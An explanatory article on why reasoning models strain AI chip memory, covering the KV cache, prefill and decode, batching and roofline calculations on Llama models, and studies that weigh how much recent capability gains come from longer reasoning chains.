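# Reasoning models and the memory limits of AI hardware since 2024

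## What does a chip do when a model writes an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than a word. Software then picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the end of the passage. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed afterward. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference.

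Training and inference both run on AI chips, also called accelerators. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as prominent examples. Since OpenAI presented its model o1 in September 2024, companies have improved models' answers partly by letting the models write more. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, and the chip has to produce every token of that chain. Producing these tokens loads the hardware quite differently from training.

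### One pass, one token

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a Transformer as a stack of identical layers, each with two main parts. The feed-forward network holds most of the weights and works on each token separately. It multiplies the token, represented as a list of several thousand numbers, by large tables of weights. Attention connects the token with the text before it. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up their values, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Software draws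 one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens follow, so servers keep them in memory, in a store that engineers call the KV cache. Each run then passes only one token through the model's layers and reads the cache. Without the cache, each run would have to process the text again from the first word.

The cache takes up more memory with every token that the model reads or writes. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the amount for the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. The weights take 26 GB at 16 bits each, and the cache for one text of 8,192 tokens takes another 6.7 GB, or about 0.8 MB per token. Later designs need less memory per token. Llama 3.1 405B has about thirty times as many weights but stores only about 500 KB per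 token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). The cache for a long input still takes tens of gigabytes.

### Training, prefill and decode

In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. Because the whole text is available from the start, the chip can process every position of a passage, and many passages, in the same pass. It reads a table of weights from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens.

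In prefill, the first phase of answering, the model has the user's whole prompt, so it processes all the tokens in parallel and fills the KV cache as it goes. Ma and Patterson of Google liken this phase to training in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) and note that arithmetic often limits it. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that on Google's TPU v5e, any prompt longer than about 240 tokens keeps the arithmetic units busy.

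Then the model starts to write, in a phase called decode, and the parallel work within the request stops. Token 501 cannot begin until token 500 exists, because token 500 is part of its input. Some software guesses a few tokens ahead and checks them together, which reduces the waiting but does not eliminate it. Each pass through the model's layers produces one token and needs all the weights again.

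A chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token, even though they never change, because it has very little room to store them next to its arithmetic units. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) compares the 50 MB of fast on-chip cache in a GPU with the 1.75 GB that a single layer of Llama 2 70B occupies. That model has 80 layers. By the time the last one has run, the first is no longer on the chip, so the chip has to fetch it from memory again for the next token.

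With the 13-billion-weight Llama, processing a 2,000-token prompt takes about the same amount of arithmetic as writing a 2,000-token reply. But the chip reads the model's 26 GB of weights roughly once for the prompt and 2,000 times for the reply, which adds up to about 52,000 GB, not counting the cache. A model generates a chain of reasoning the same way it generates a reply, so each token of reasoning requires another reading of the weights.

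### What the hardware contributes to a step

Suppose this model runs on eight TPU v5e chips and is writing the next token after 8,192 others. Four properties of the hardware affect how long that takes.

Memory capacity, the number of bytes a chip's memory can hold, determines whether the model can run at all, because the weights and cache both have to fit. One v5e holds about 17 GB, too little for even this small model. Nvidia's H100 holds 80 GB, but Llama 3 70B needs 140 GB for its weights alone at 16 bits. In most datacentre accelerators this memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. That saves arithmetic, but as Patel and Singh point out, all the experts still have to stay in memory because the next token may use any of them.

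Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second. Together, the eight chips can read about 6.6 trillion bytes per second. To produce the new token, they must read the 26 GB of weights and the 6.7 GB of cache, which takes at least 5 milliseconds.

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the most floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, that it can do per second at a stated number precision. A v5e can do 197 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so our step needs about 26 billion operations for the weights, which eight chips at their peak could finish in 16 microseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99 percent of the 5 milliseconds. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations done per byte read from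 memory. A v5e's arithmetic and memory are in balance at about 240 operations per byte. Below that ratio, memory limits the speed, and this decode step does only about one operation per byte.

Interconnect means the links that chips use to exchange data when a model is too large for one chip or would run too slowly on it. If each of the eight chips holds a slice of every layer, each computes only a partial result, and the chips then have to combine these results. In decode these messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that the fixed delay of each message then matters more than the link's bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, reports that on an Nvidia H100 machine, one common protocol for combining results takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte. The 5-millisecond figure excludes such delays, so a real system would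 be slower.

### Sharing one reading among many users

A server can fill the idle time with other people's requests. Every request uses the same weights, so the chips can read them once and apply them to the next token of many requests. The number of requests that share a reading is the batch size. Reading the weights takes about as long for one request as for many, so a larger batch produces far more tokens per second in total, but each user waits a little longer for an answer.

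Adding requests to a batch can slow a language model considerably, because each request has its own KV cache, which the chips have to read for that request alone. The table gives theoretical figures from How To Scale Your Model for the same Llama model on eight v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens in every request. The speeds per request are calculated from those figures by division.

| Batch size | Memory needed | Time per step | Serial speed (tokens/s per request) | Throughput (tokens/s, all requests) |
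|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 GB | 5.0 ms | 201 | 201 |
| 8 | 80 GB | 12.1 ms | 82 | 659 |
| 16 | 133 GB | 20.3 ms | 49 | 788 |
| 64 | 455 GB | 69.3 ms | 14 | 923 |

Serial speed is tokens per second within a single request, and throughput is tokens per second summed over all requests on a chip or system. Going from one request to sixteen almost quadruples throughput but cuts each user's serial speed to a quarter. This machine can hold only about sixteen requests because its eight chips have about 137 GB of memory in total, so the last row is a calculation for a system with more memory. Llama 2 13B is a demanding example because its cache is large. According to calculations in the same chapter, 64 requests would fit if the cache were one fifth the size, and the chips could produce close to 3,800 tokens a second.

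Whether serial speed or throughput matters more depends on whether someone is waiting for the answer. According to Epoch AI, ten tokens per second counted as fast enough a few years ago, because people read at about that pace. But users don't read along with a reasoning chain of 30,000 tokens, which would take fifty minutes to finish at that speed. A company that processes documents overnight can accept low serial speed in exchange for higher throughput, which is cheaper per token.

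### Training FLOP and the arrival of o1

Before 2024, people who wanted a single measure of AI progress usually chose the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, explained that better algorithms and data also drive progress but are hard to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". OpenAI thought the compute used to train a single model was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are, and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months from about 2012. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) then reported that performance followed precise power laws in model size, dataset size and training compute, which gave the measure a stronger theoretical basis. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) assembled 123 milestone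 systems on the same premise, but found a slower doubling of about six months since 2010. Training compute could also be estimated from chip specifications. When OpenAI could not count operations directly, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak FLOP/s, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. This method works as long as the arithmetic units are busy for a fairly steady share of the time. They were during training, so people could treat peak FLOP/s as a fair summary of how useful a chip was.

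OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model that this number describes less well. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes complete attempts at a task, or rollouts, and training reinforces what earned a good score. Accuracy rose with more of this training, and also when the finished model had more time to think. o1 solved 74 percent of a hard school mathematics exam, against 12 percent for its predecessor GPT-4o. Engineers call the second effect inference scaling: a model performs better when it uses more computation to answer, through longer chains of reasoning or more attempts. Total training FLOP does not include that computation. OpenAI remarked that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but did not list them. Ma and Patterson later listed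 the constraints on the hardware side as memory capacity and memory bandwidth, along with interconnect when the extra memory a model needs forces it onto more chips. They do not count arithmetic among the bottlenecks.

The timing at least fits the idea that longer generation matters for capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the best models' pace of improvement to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, although o1 itself came five months later. If capability does come from longer generation, a forecaster who extends the curve of peak FLOP/s may be extending the wrong curve, and it is not obvious whether the forecast would be too high or too low. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page carried a first comparison based on its Inference Performance Index (IPI), which uses a chip's arithmetic, memory and interconnect to model how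 much agent work it can serve (agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps). By that measure the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold by 8-bit arithmetic alone.

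## How much of the recent capability gain depends on long generation?

Memory would matter much less for AI progress if models could do without their long chains of reasoning. Perhaps most of the improvement since 2024 came from better training, and companies could shorten the reasoning with little loss. The ideal test would compare a reasoning model with the exact model its company started from, at many different answer lengths. Companies could easily run this test, but outsiders have only a handful of imperfectly matched pairs of models to compare.

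### The o1 results

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, the school mathematics exam, one against computation used in training and the other against computation used to think before answering. In both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, but the computation axis is logarithmic. Each further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor, so the amount needed soon becomes large.

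The straight line is weak evidence of how the model achieved its results. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that brute force, where a model simply tries a problem many times, looks much the same on such a chart. Its success rate also has a nearly straight stretch on a logarithmic axis, which is the middle of an S-curve. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he found little in OpenAI's published numbers to show by how much. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the same line from a simplified model in which answering a question is a partly random walk through a graph of learned skills. So the shape seems to be common to many ways of using computation to answer a question.

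The appendix to OpenAI's announcement offers a better test because it also reports results for the older GPT-4o with more attempts. GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each (the main text gives 12 percent) and 13.4 percent with 64 attempts and a majority vote. o1 solved 74 percent with a single attempt. Voting is a limited way to use more attempts, since it helps only when the right answer is already among the most common ones. Still, GPT-4o gained only four points from writing 64 solutions to every problem, so the volume of text alone cannot explain the 60-point gap that remains. Training must have changed how o1 uses additional tokens.

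Two pairs of open models give a rough idea of the gain outside OpenAI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that followed a month later, scores 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released one version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length, which scores 144.8, and another that answers directly, which scores 139.0. Reasoning models have recently advanced by 14 points a year, so a lead of about six points equals roughly five months of progress. The DeepSeek pair may understate the effect because, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, V3 had already been trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

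### Longer answers or better training?

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor, and it writes more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of these two changes. He used Epoch AI's benchmark runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with its thinking switched off or with various limits on how much it thinks. He used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model before reasoning training.

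Ord plotted each run's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens written and drew a line through the points for Claude 3.7. The older model falls slightly below this line. The vertical gap is the gain from training without any extra text. Ord attributes the rest of the gain, the rise along the line to Claude 3.7's longest answers, to length. He did this for MATH level 5 (competition problems for school students), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME).

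| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers, and this increase brought a gain of 28 points, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase in length. Ord notes that the 92 percent figure for Mock AIME depends partly on his use of a straight line, because scores cannot fall below zero and the true curve must flatten near the bottom. With an S-curve instead, training's share of the gain grows but is still clearly the smaller one.

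The result is based on one pair of models from one company, and two of the three benchmarks test mathematics. It also assumes that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 on that version of Claude 3.5. Ord points out that if Claude 3.7 had other improvements too, reasoning training accounts for even less of the gain when outputs are the same length.

A deeper problem is that the percentages depend on the order of counting. Ord first measures what training adds to short answers, then what length adds to the trained model. One could equally measure length first, by letting the older model write 30 times as much, and credit training with the rest of the gain. Ord's charts don't include the data for this, because they show the older model only as a single point. But GPT-4o gained four points from 64 attempts, which suggests that length would earn little credit on its own. Training and length work together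 here because, as Ord writes, training teaches the model to use longer chains productively.

Which of the two caused the gain matters little for the hardware, because Claude 3.7 would lose most of its lead on these benchmarks if its answers had to be as short as Claude 3.5's.

Epoch AI had earlier found a more even split using the same two models. It measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a company would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same score without reasoning. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute within one family of models, then read off the compute that matched the reasoning model's score. o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA was about ninefold. For Claude 3.7, the central estimate was about tenfold, within a range from no gain to a hundredfold. About half of this gain was present with Claude 3.7's thinking switched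 off, and switching it on added the other half. If the total is tenfold, each half multiplies compute by a little over three.

Much of the disagreement with Ord is over how to count the version with thinking switched off, which still works through problems in its visible answer and writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Epoch AI acknowledged this problem but attributed the version's whole lead to training, while Ord attributed the part that came with extra text to longer generation. Ord's method suits a question about memory better, because the chip has to produce those tokens whether or not they are labeled as thinking.

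### Will the next gains need longer answers too?

Ord's decomposition covers one past generation of models, but he went on to argue in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) that the pattern will persist. He wrote that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive AI progress, so more of the future gains will have to come from inference scaling. He concluded that progress will be slower than many people expect.

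Part of his case comes from the slopes of the two o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his reading that a hundredfold increase in answering computation raised o1's score from about 20 to about 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent. The second slope is roughly half the first, so going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much of it. This estimate is very sensitive to how one reads the charts. Using 33 points per hundredfold increase instead of 30 gives about 4,000.

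Epoch AI similarly objects in its reply that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts have few points. There are other good reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. Training methods improve, and in one comparison of two reinforcement learning algorithms, the better one had more than twice the slope, although at far smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning in 2024, when it was still a small part of the cost of training.

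They do much less to weaken the claim that gains come with longer output, which Epoch AI largely accepts. Reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of computation, but largely by letting them use longer outputs, including calls to tools. Harder tasks often need more steps, and training does not seem to fit many more steps into each pass through the model. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that without written reasoning, even GPT-5.5 reaches 50 percent reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, this length has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, about half as fast as on software tasks with reasoning allowed.

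A model may write ten times as much because it is reasoning more about the same problem or because the problem is ten times as large. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, reserves the term inference scaling for the first case. It proposes measuring the cost of a model's work as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If that fraction stays constant as tasks get longer, companies can keep moving to longer tasks, but if it keeps rising, the gains run out once the model costs as much as the person.

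Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly sustainable, except for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it thinks probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. But the curves in its post use made-up data to illustrate the author's expectations. A reader suggested checking whether the length of tasks that models can complete doubles more slowly than the cost of running models on those tasks.

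Redwood's distinction matters for whether customers will pay, but it matters less for the load on the chip. With the same model and context length, a chip reads about as many bytes to generate a million tokens of routine software work as it does to generate a million tokens for one difficult proof. Large tasks may even create more load in total, since there are so many of them and each is worth paying for.

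### Did reasoning cause the faster progress since 2024?

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. This at first appears to be evidence from a much broader set of models. The paper also reports a similar acceleration, of 40 percent in October 2024, in the time horizon tracked by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time.

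Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of the data and checked how well each predicted the later part. Three of its four measures showed a clear acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor across these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

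Answers did get longer over the same period, a trend Epoch AI has observed in responses to benchmark questions. In its runs, Claude 3.7 without extended thinking produced two to three times as much output as Claude 3.5. Turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, making the answers roughly 20 to 60 times as long as Claude 3.5's.

But within the same few months, companies used more computation on answers, relied more on reinforcement learning, and started producing models that write out their reasoning, so a trend line cannot be used to separate the effects of these changes. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its rules allow models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that companies have not trained for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about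 a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to see.

The uneven progress of non-reasoning models is a further reason for caution. They gained an average of 6 points a year in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, but between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 their best score rose by only 1.4 points, from 126.2 to 127.6. By February 2025 GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, had reached 137.6, a rate of about 11 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so these rates are approximate. Still, conventional models were already improving faster in 2024 for reasons unrelated to writing long chains before an answer, which would explain why the break in the trend comes five months before o1.

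After that, reasoning models set the records. Long generation seems likely to account for a good part of the faster pace since late 2024, but the timing alone cannot establish how much.

### Where extra tokens buy little

Reasoning helps on most benchmarks but not all. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of them. On most of the others, the reasoning models led by more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's creative writing test. OpenAI likewise found that human evaluators preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

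Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training works best where software can check the answer, because that gives a clear signal for improvement. This is probably right in general, but it does not predict individual cases very well. For example, reasoning models also do better on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. The 10 percent figure is likely too low for work outside benchmarks, because benchmark writers prefer tasks with easily checked answers, which suit reasoning models.

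Even on suitable tasks, generating more text brings diminishing gains, and sometimes none. o1 answered 77.3 percent of the GPQA questions correctly with one attempt and 78.0 percent with a vote among 64. On the biology questions in that set, the vote brought no improvement; the score fell from 69.2 to 68.4 percent, a drop too small to mean much. Long chains also suffer from limits on context length, weaker attention over long texts and susceptibility to bias, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues.

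OpenAI sells Pro versions of its recent models that use more computation for each answer. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 Pro leads the standard GPT-5.2 by 1.8 points, GPT-5.4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 2.1, and GPT-5.5 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 3.0. At 14 points a year, these leads amount to between six and eleven weeks of progress, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. For a model that already reasons at length, additional computation now raises the score on a general index much less than the step to reasoning did.

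Newer models can also reach an old score with far fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Companies can also train models to reason more concisely, and Anthropic considerably shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

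This is the best evidence against treating long chains as a fixed requirement. But according to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching that FrontierMath score fell only about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. Part of the higher price may be profit. If part of it reflects a larger model, with more weights to read for every token, memory traffic fell by less than the token count did. The comparison also holds the score at 27 percent, whereas companies can use the tokens they save on old problems to work on harder ones.

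### Many attempts instead of one long chain

A model can also use more tokens by making several attempts at once. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call this parallel inference scaling, as opposed to sequential scaling, which lengthens a single chain of reasoning. The best mix of the two depends on the difficulty of the task and the strength of the model.

OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, shows that parallel attempts can raise a model's score. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and gave it ten hours to solve six problems, the same as the contestants. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and submitted 50, chosen using test cases and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas random submissions would have averaged 156. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions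 per problem, the system scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold.

These gains depend on being able to recognise a good attempt. In the relaxed contest, the official judging checked 10,000 attempts per problem, which few real tasks allow. On the AIME, o1 scored 74 percent with one attempt, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000.

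Parallel attempts are easier to serve than one chain of the same total length. The chips can batch them like requests from different users, so the user doesn't have to wait for 64 chains to be generated one after another. But each attempt needs its own KV cache. If companies get more of their gains from parallel attempts, they will need less serial speed and more memory capacity.

### Agents and stored context

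Agents change the workload again, because much of their input repeats from one turn to the next. In each turn, the model writes a short command, for example to open a file, and software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes the next command. If the server has kept the KV cache from the previous turn, it can skip prefill for the tokens it has already processed. Providers charge much less for these cached tokens.

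a16z's *The State of AI* describes this as the fastest-growing kind of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, with longer prompts and more turns per session. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports OpenRouter figures for August 2026: 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for human users, in a seven-day average. Agents had overtaken humans only in February. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, and these also accounted for nearly all of the relative growth.

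The figures come from a single platform, OpenRouter, and a16z, the venture capital firm that published the cached share, is an investor in it. OpenRouter decides who counts as an agent by combining seven signals, such as how often a customer's requests call tools, and puts unclear cases in a separate mixed category. The figures measure tokens, not spending. A call-centre consultancy saw something similar, though only in its own use of Anthropic's Claude Code, where 96 percent of all input in September was old conversation.

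A share this high does not require very long sessions, because each turn counts the earlier text again. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the first request contains 1,000, the second 2,000 and the thirteenth 13,000, which makes 91,000 in total. Of these, 78,000, or 86 percent, have appeared in an earlier request. If 85 percent of the agent tokens in OpenRouter's total are repeats, models read or wrote about 1.1 trillion for the first time. So agents' fivefold lead over humans is a poor measure of how much text they generate.

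The cached tokens still take up memory. At Llama 3.1 405B's 500 KB per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens occupies 50 GB. If the model then writes a command of 200 tokens, the chips have to read that cache about 200 times, or 10,000 GB, besides the weights. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they would have to read only about 100 GB of cache for the same command. While the agent waits for a program to finish, the server has to keep the 50 GB somewhere or compute it again afterward.

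## Why is decode limited by memory, and when is it not?

To generate the next token for every request in a batch, a chip has to read the weights and all the KV caches from memory and do the model's arithmetic. Good software overlaps the two jobs, fetching the next table of weights while the chip is still computing with the last one, so the slower job determines how long each step takes. Engineers use roofline analysis to work out which job is slower. It requires only the model's dimensions and a few figures from the chip's datasheet.

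### The shortest possible step

Suppose a model has P weights of w bytes each, and a chip with bandwidth B and peak arithmetic speed F serves b requests at once. Each request has a context of s tokens, counting both the prompt and what the model has written so far, and every one of those tokens takes up k bytes of cache. A step then takes at least as long as the larger of these two times:

Memory time = (P × w + b × s × k) ÷ B

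Arithmetic time = (2 × P × b) ÷ F

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the first line, the batch size multiplies only the cache, because all requests share one read of the weights. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, likewise splits a decode step of Llama 3.1 70B into a fixed cost for the weights and a variable cost for the caches. The second line omits the arithmetic of attention, which is small at short contexts and always takes less time than the memory reads in the examples below.

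The cache per token depends on the design of the attention layers. Each layer runs attention several times side by side, in units called heads, and stores keys and values for some or all of them. The number of bytes is

k = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 covers one key and one value. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works this out for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. The much smaller Llama 2 13B needs two and a half times as much because it stores keys and values for all 40 of its heads.

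### Batching helps with the weights but not with the caches

A larger batch helps by raising arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. Each weight takes up w bytes and is used in two operations per request, so the weight multiplications for a batch of b requests have an intensity of 2b ÷ w. With one-byte weights, a single request gives 2 operations per byte and a hundred requests give 200. A large enough batch can therefore keep the arithmetic units fully used.

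Batching leaves attention's ratio of operations to bytes unchanged, because each request has its own cache of keys and values to read. To compare a new token's query with one stored key, a head does 128 multiplications and 128 additions, and adding in the matching value takes as many again, for a total of 512 operations. The chip reads 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, or 512 bytes at two bytes each, so it does one operation per byte. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight query heads share the same keys and values, which raises the figure to eight.

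Eight operations per byte is very little for a modern accelerator. According to Singh, Nvidia's H100 needs about 295 to keep its 16-bit arithmetic units busy, the newer B200 about 281 and AMD's MI300X about 247. The intensity of a whole decode step lies between that of the weights and that of the caches, and it moves toward that of the caches as contexts get longer. Singh calculates that at 128,000 tokens, no batch size could lift Llama 3 70B above 11.3 operations per byte.

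Prefill avoids this problem because many queries use each stored key during the same pass. For attention without shared heads, How To Scale Your Model derives an arithmetic intensity of about half the prompt length, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens gives about 1,000 operations per byte, while the same formula gives one operation per byte in decode.

Measurements on a real GPU fit this account. In *PackKV*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Code Llama 7B, an older model without shared heads, with a context of 100,000 tokens. The cache took up 50 GB and the weights 14 GB. The GPU spent 93.71 percent of its working time multiplying tables of numbers by a single list, an operation limited by memory because it uses each number it reads just once. That share covers work on the weights and the cache together.

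### When the caches outweigh the weights

The two parts of the memory time are equal when b × s × k equals P × w. The context length at which this happens is

s = (P × w) ÷ (b × k)

The chip spends most of its reading time on weights below this length and on caches above it. Doubling the batch size halves the crossover length, because batch size is in the denominator. For Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights, Singh puts the crossover at 427,200 tokens for a single request, 13,400 for a batch of 32 and 1,700 for a batch of 256. One-byte weights halve each of these lengths.

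A company that serves many users at once therefore reaches the crossover at ordinary lengths, while someone running a model alone may never reach it, so the company gains more from shrinking the cache. In Singh's calculation, an eightfold reduction speeds up decode at 128,000 tokens by a factor of 1.25 for one request and 4.82 for a batch of 32.

### A 70-billion-weight model on one H200

Meta publishes the dimensions of its Llama models, so anyone can check the numbers for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same layers and heads as Llama 3 70B. It is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all the weights. At one byte each, the weights take 70 GB and fit on one Nvidia H200. NVIDIA's datasheet for the chip (2023) lists 141 GB of memory, 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth and 3,958 TFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic (a TFLOP is a trillion operations). The last figure is marked "with sparsity" in a footnote, referring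 to a mode that skips half the weights in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the chip runs at half that rate, about 1,979 TFLOP/s.

Reading 70 GB of weights at 4.8 TB/s takes 14.6 milliseconds. Each token needs 140 billion operations, which take 0.071 milliseconds at the peak rate. If reading the caches took no time, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights in a batch of about 206 requests, and would limit decode speed in larger batches.

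After loading the weights, the chip has 71 GB left for caches. The cache for a 1,000-token context takes up 0.33 GB, so 216 requests fit. The chip has to read all 216 caches in every step, and together they are as large as the weights. Reading memory therefore takes 29.3 milliseconds, twice as long as reading the weights alone, while the arithmetic takes 15.3. If the chip read only the weights, 216 requests would be just enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. With the caches, memory still limits throughput, to about 7,400 tokens per second. With contexts of 32,000 tokens, each cache takes up 10.5 GB, only six requests fit, and throughput falls to about 220 tokens per second.

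| Context (tokens) | Requests that fit | Memory time per step | Arithmetic time per step | Throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 866 | 29.4 ms | 61.3 ms | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 216 | 29.3 ms | 15.3 ms | 7,400 |
| 8,000 | 27 | 29.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 920 |
| 32,000 | 6 | 27.7 ms | 0.4 ms | 220 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 23.3 ms | 0.1 ms | 43 |

The memory time hardly changes from row to row because the server always runs as many requests as fit in memory. The chip therefore reads nearly its whole memory once per step, which takes up to 29.4 milliseconds. The rows differ in how many requests get a token from each read. The arithmetic column counts only the weights. Attention would add a few tenths of a millisecond in the last row.

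Doubling one property of the chip at a time shows how much each of them matters here.

| Chip | Throughput at 1,000 tokens | Throughput at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 7,400 | 220 |
| With twice the peak FLOP/s | 7,400 | 220 |
| With twice the memory capacity | 11,000 | 340 |
| With twice the memory bandwidth | 14,100 | 430 |

Faster arithmetic doesn't help in either case. More memory capacity lets more requests share each read of the weights, but the chip then has more caches to read, so throughput rises by only about half. Each user also waits longer for the next token. At 32,000 tokens, a step takes 58 milliseconds instead of 28. Doubling the bandwidth instead doubles throughput and halves the wait at 32,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, throughput slightly less than doubles, because arithmetic then takes longer than reading memory.

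### How far to trust the example

These are upper limits, which assume that the chip reaches its full bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed, that all requests have the same length, and that only weights and caches occupy the memory. If the software needs a tenth of the memory, only 173 short requests or five long ones fit. Singh cites measurements in which older systems, which reserved cache space for each request in advance, wasted 60 to 80 percent of that space, while systems that allocate memory in small blocks waste less than 4 percent.

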